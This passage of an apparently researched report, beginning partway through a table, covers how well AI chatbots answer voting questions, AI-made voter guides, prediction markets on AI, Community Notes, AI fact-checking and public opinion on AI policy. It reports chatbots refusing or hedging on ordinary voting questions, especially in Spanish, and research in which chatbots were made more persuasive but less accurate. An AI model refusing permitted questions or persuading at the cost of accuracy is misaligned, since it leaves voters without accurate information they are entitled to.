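| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

With 150 English questions per model, chance could easily explain the gap between the first two models, but not the gap between them and the other four. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The study deliberately chose difficult states, where rules had recently changed or were being fought over in court, so the results probably overstate the national error rate.

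Every model did worse in Spanish than in English, with the overall share of accurate and complete answers falling from 71% to 55%. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Schaul and Duncan gave six chatbots a harder task: making a voter guide for an address in every county in the country. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local Wyoming politicians as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often relied on websites that also appeared to have been made with AI. In 48% of cases, they didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Wilkins (2026) seems to overstate this finding in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reporting that chatbots were "getting basic information wrong" at rates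 of up to 48%. Omitting the district makes a guide less useful but, unlike naming the wrong district, doesn't direct voters to the wrong race.

A chatbot's error rate also needs to be compared with that of the sources voters would otherwise use. In an experiment described in a Carnegie Endowment review (2026), people who used chatbots to research issues such as immigration and climate change gained as much political knowledge as those who used Google. Other research in the review suggests that people who learn from AI summaries may gain shallower knowledge. Issues such as immigration are also easier for a chatbot than a county's rules on postal ballots, because they change slowly and thousands of web pages discuss them.

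### Prediction markets in the news

Voters can also look up the odds on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on which company's model will top a public ranking at the end of the month, or when a company will release its next model. News organisations increasingly quote these odds. In December 2025, CNN and CNBC agreed to use Kalshi's data in their coverage.

Viewers see a prediction market's percentage but not how many people traded or exactly what they were betting on. A market on which company will have the "best" AI model may pay out according to a website where users vote for the answer they prefer. Viewers could take the price as the chance that a company is ahead in AI, when it is the chance that the company's model will rank first in those votes.

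Large markets can raise concerns about manipulation too. Polymarket's market on the 2024 presidential election attracted over $3 billion in trading, much more than AI questions usually do. That October, one French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through several accounts, and the price of a Trump win rose well above the probability given by poll-based forecasts. Commentators suspected that somebody was pushing up the price to generate favourable headlines for Trump. Polymarket concluded that the trader simply believed Trump would win, and Trump did win. But people reading the price at the time could not tell whether the bets reflected confidence or an attempt at manipulation.

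In a field experiment, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) manipulated prices in 817 markets on Manifold, choosing at random whether to push each price up or down. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later, and they were smaller in markets with more traders. Manifold uses play money, so nobody could earn a living by correcting the prices, and real-money markets may recover faster. However, many questions about AI attract few traders compared with a presidential election.

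Insider trading is a particular problem for prediction markets on AI, because a few hundred employees may know when a model is coming out. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Such trades make prices more accurate, which helps people who use them as forecasts. But they also take money from other traders, who may then leave, and an employee with a large enough bet might try to change the release date.

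### Corrections from crowds and chatbots

Much of what people read about AI on social media is wrong, and platforms have tried letting users correct it. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, and a note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. This makes the notes slow to appear but fairly reliable. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate.

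Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) used about 40,000 posts to estimate how notes affect a post's spread. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. The ratio of these figures implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived, so adding notes sooner would do more good than writing them better.

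AI can check a claim in seconds, but its accuracy has varied between tests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time in an August 2026 test. In the election test by de la Fuente and her colleagues, no model endorsed false or misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Muse Spark gave vague or hedging answers to 22% of them and Gemini to 18%. In an older test by the company NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

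The same models that were good at rejecting myths about voting machines got deadlines wrong. Fact-checkers have been rebutting the myths for years, so the rebuttals appear many times in training data, but a county may publish a new deadline on a single web page. Claims about AI often have similarly few sources. A chatbot asked whether a model released last week did what its maker says may find little except the maker's announcement.

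Accurate fact-checks don't always help readers. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by an early version of ChatGPT, which caught most of the false ones. On average, readers became no better at telling true headlines from false ones, partly because the model wrongly labelled some true headlines as false and people then believed them less. Conversation may work better. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with about 2,200 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed, and argue against it using evidence that addressed their specific reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later.

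AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, found that only 9% were highly likely to consider information factual if an AI bot or agent had verified it, the lowest figure for any of the 12 characteristics in the poll. The highest was 60%, for information based on data. These results are compatible with the persuasiveness of Costello and his colleagues' chatbot, because it offered people evidence instead of asking them to accept its verdict. Chatbots' ability to persuade could also be used for harm. The Carnegie Endowment review describes research in which training and prompting made chatbots more persuasive but less accurate.

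### Public opinion and AI policy

Better-informed citizens will affect AI policy only if politicians respond to them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, about 4.9 million by members of the public and 1,477 by members of Congress, to test whether rises in the public's attention tended to come before rises in Congress's. The public's attention did tend to rise first for AI in general and for AI's role in the economy, but not for its ethical and social implications, where advocates of public participation think citizens have most to contribute.

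Congress tweeted about ethics almost as often as about innovation (413 and 417 times), so a lack of interest in ethics doesn't explain the difference. On ethics, members seem to have followed someone other than the public. The public posted nearly four times as much about innovation as about ethics, which may have made the innovation posts easier to notice. In the 2021 email experiment, which Schiff also helped run, state legislators responded as well to ethical messages as to economic ones, but those messages came from a think tank rather than from constituents.

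Schiff is cautious about calling the pattern influence. If a company announces a striking new system, the public may tweet about it that evening, and a member of Congress may tweet about it three days later without having read the public's tweets. Tweeting about AI is also very different from voting on bills, and people who tweeted about AI in 2018 were not typical voters.

Far more people have an opinion now. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. This agreement puts limited pressure on politicians, because hardly anyone opposes human control of AI and a legislator can endorse it without supporting any particular bill. At the end of 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem, which suggests that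 few would change their vote over it. Those willing to do so would have no obvious party to choose, since 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.
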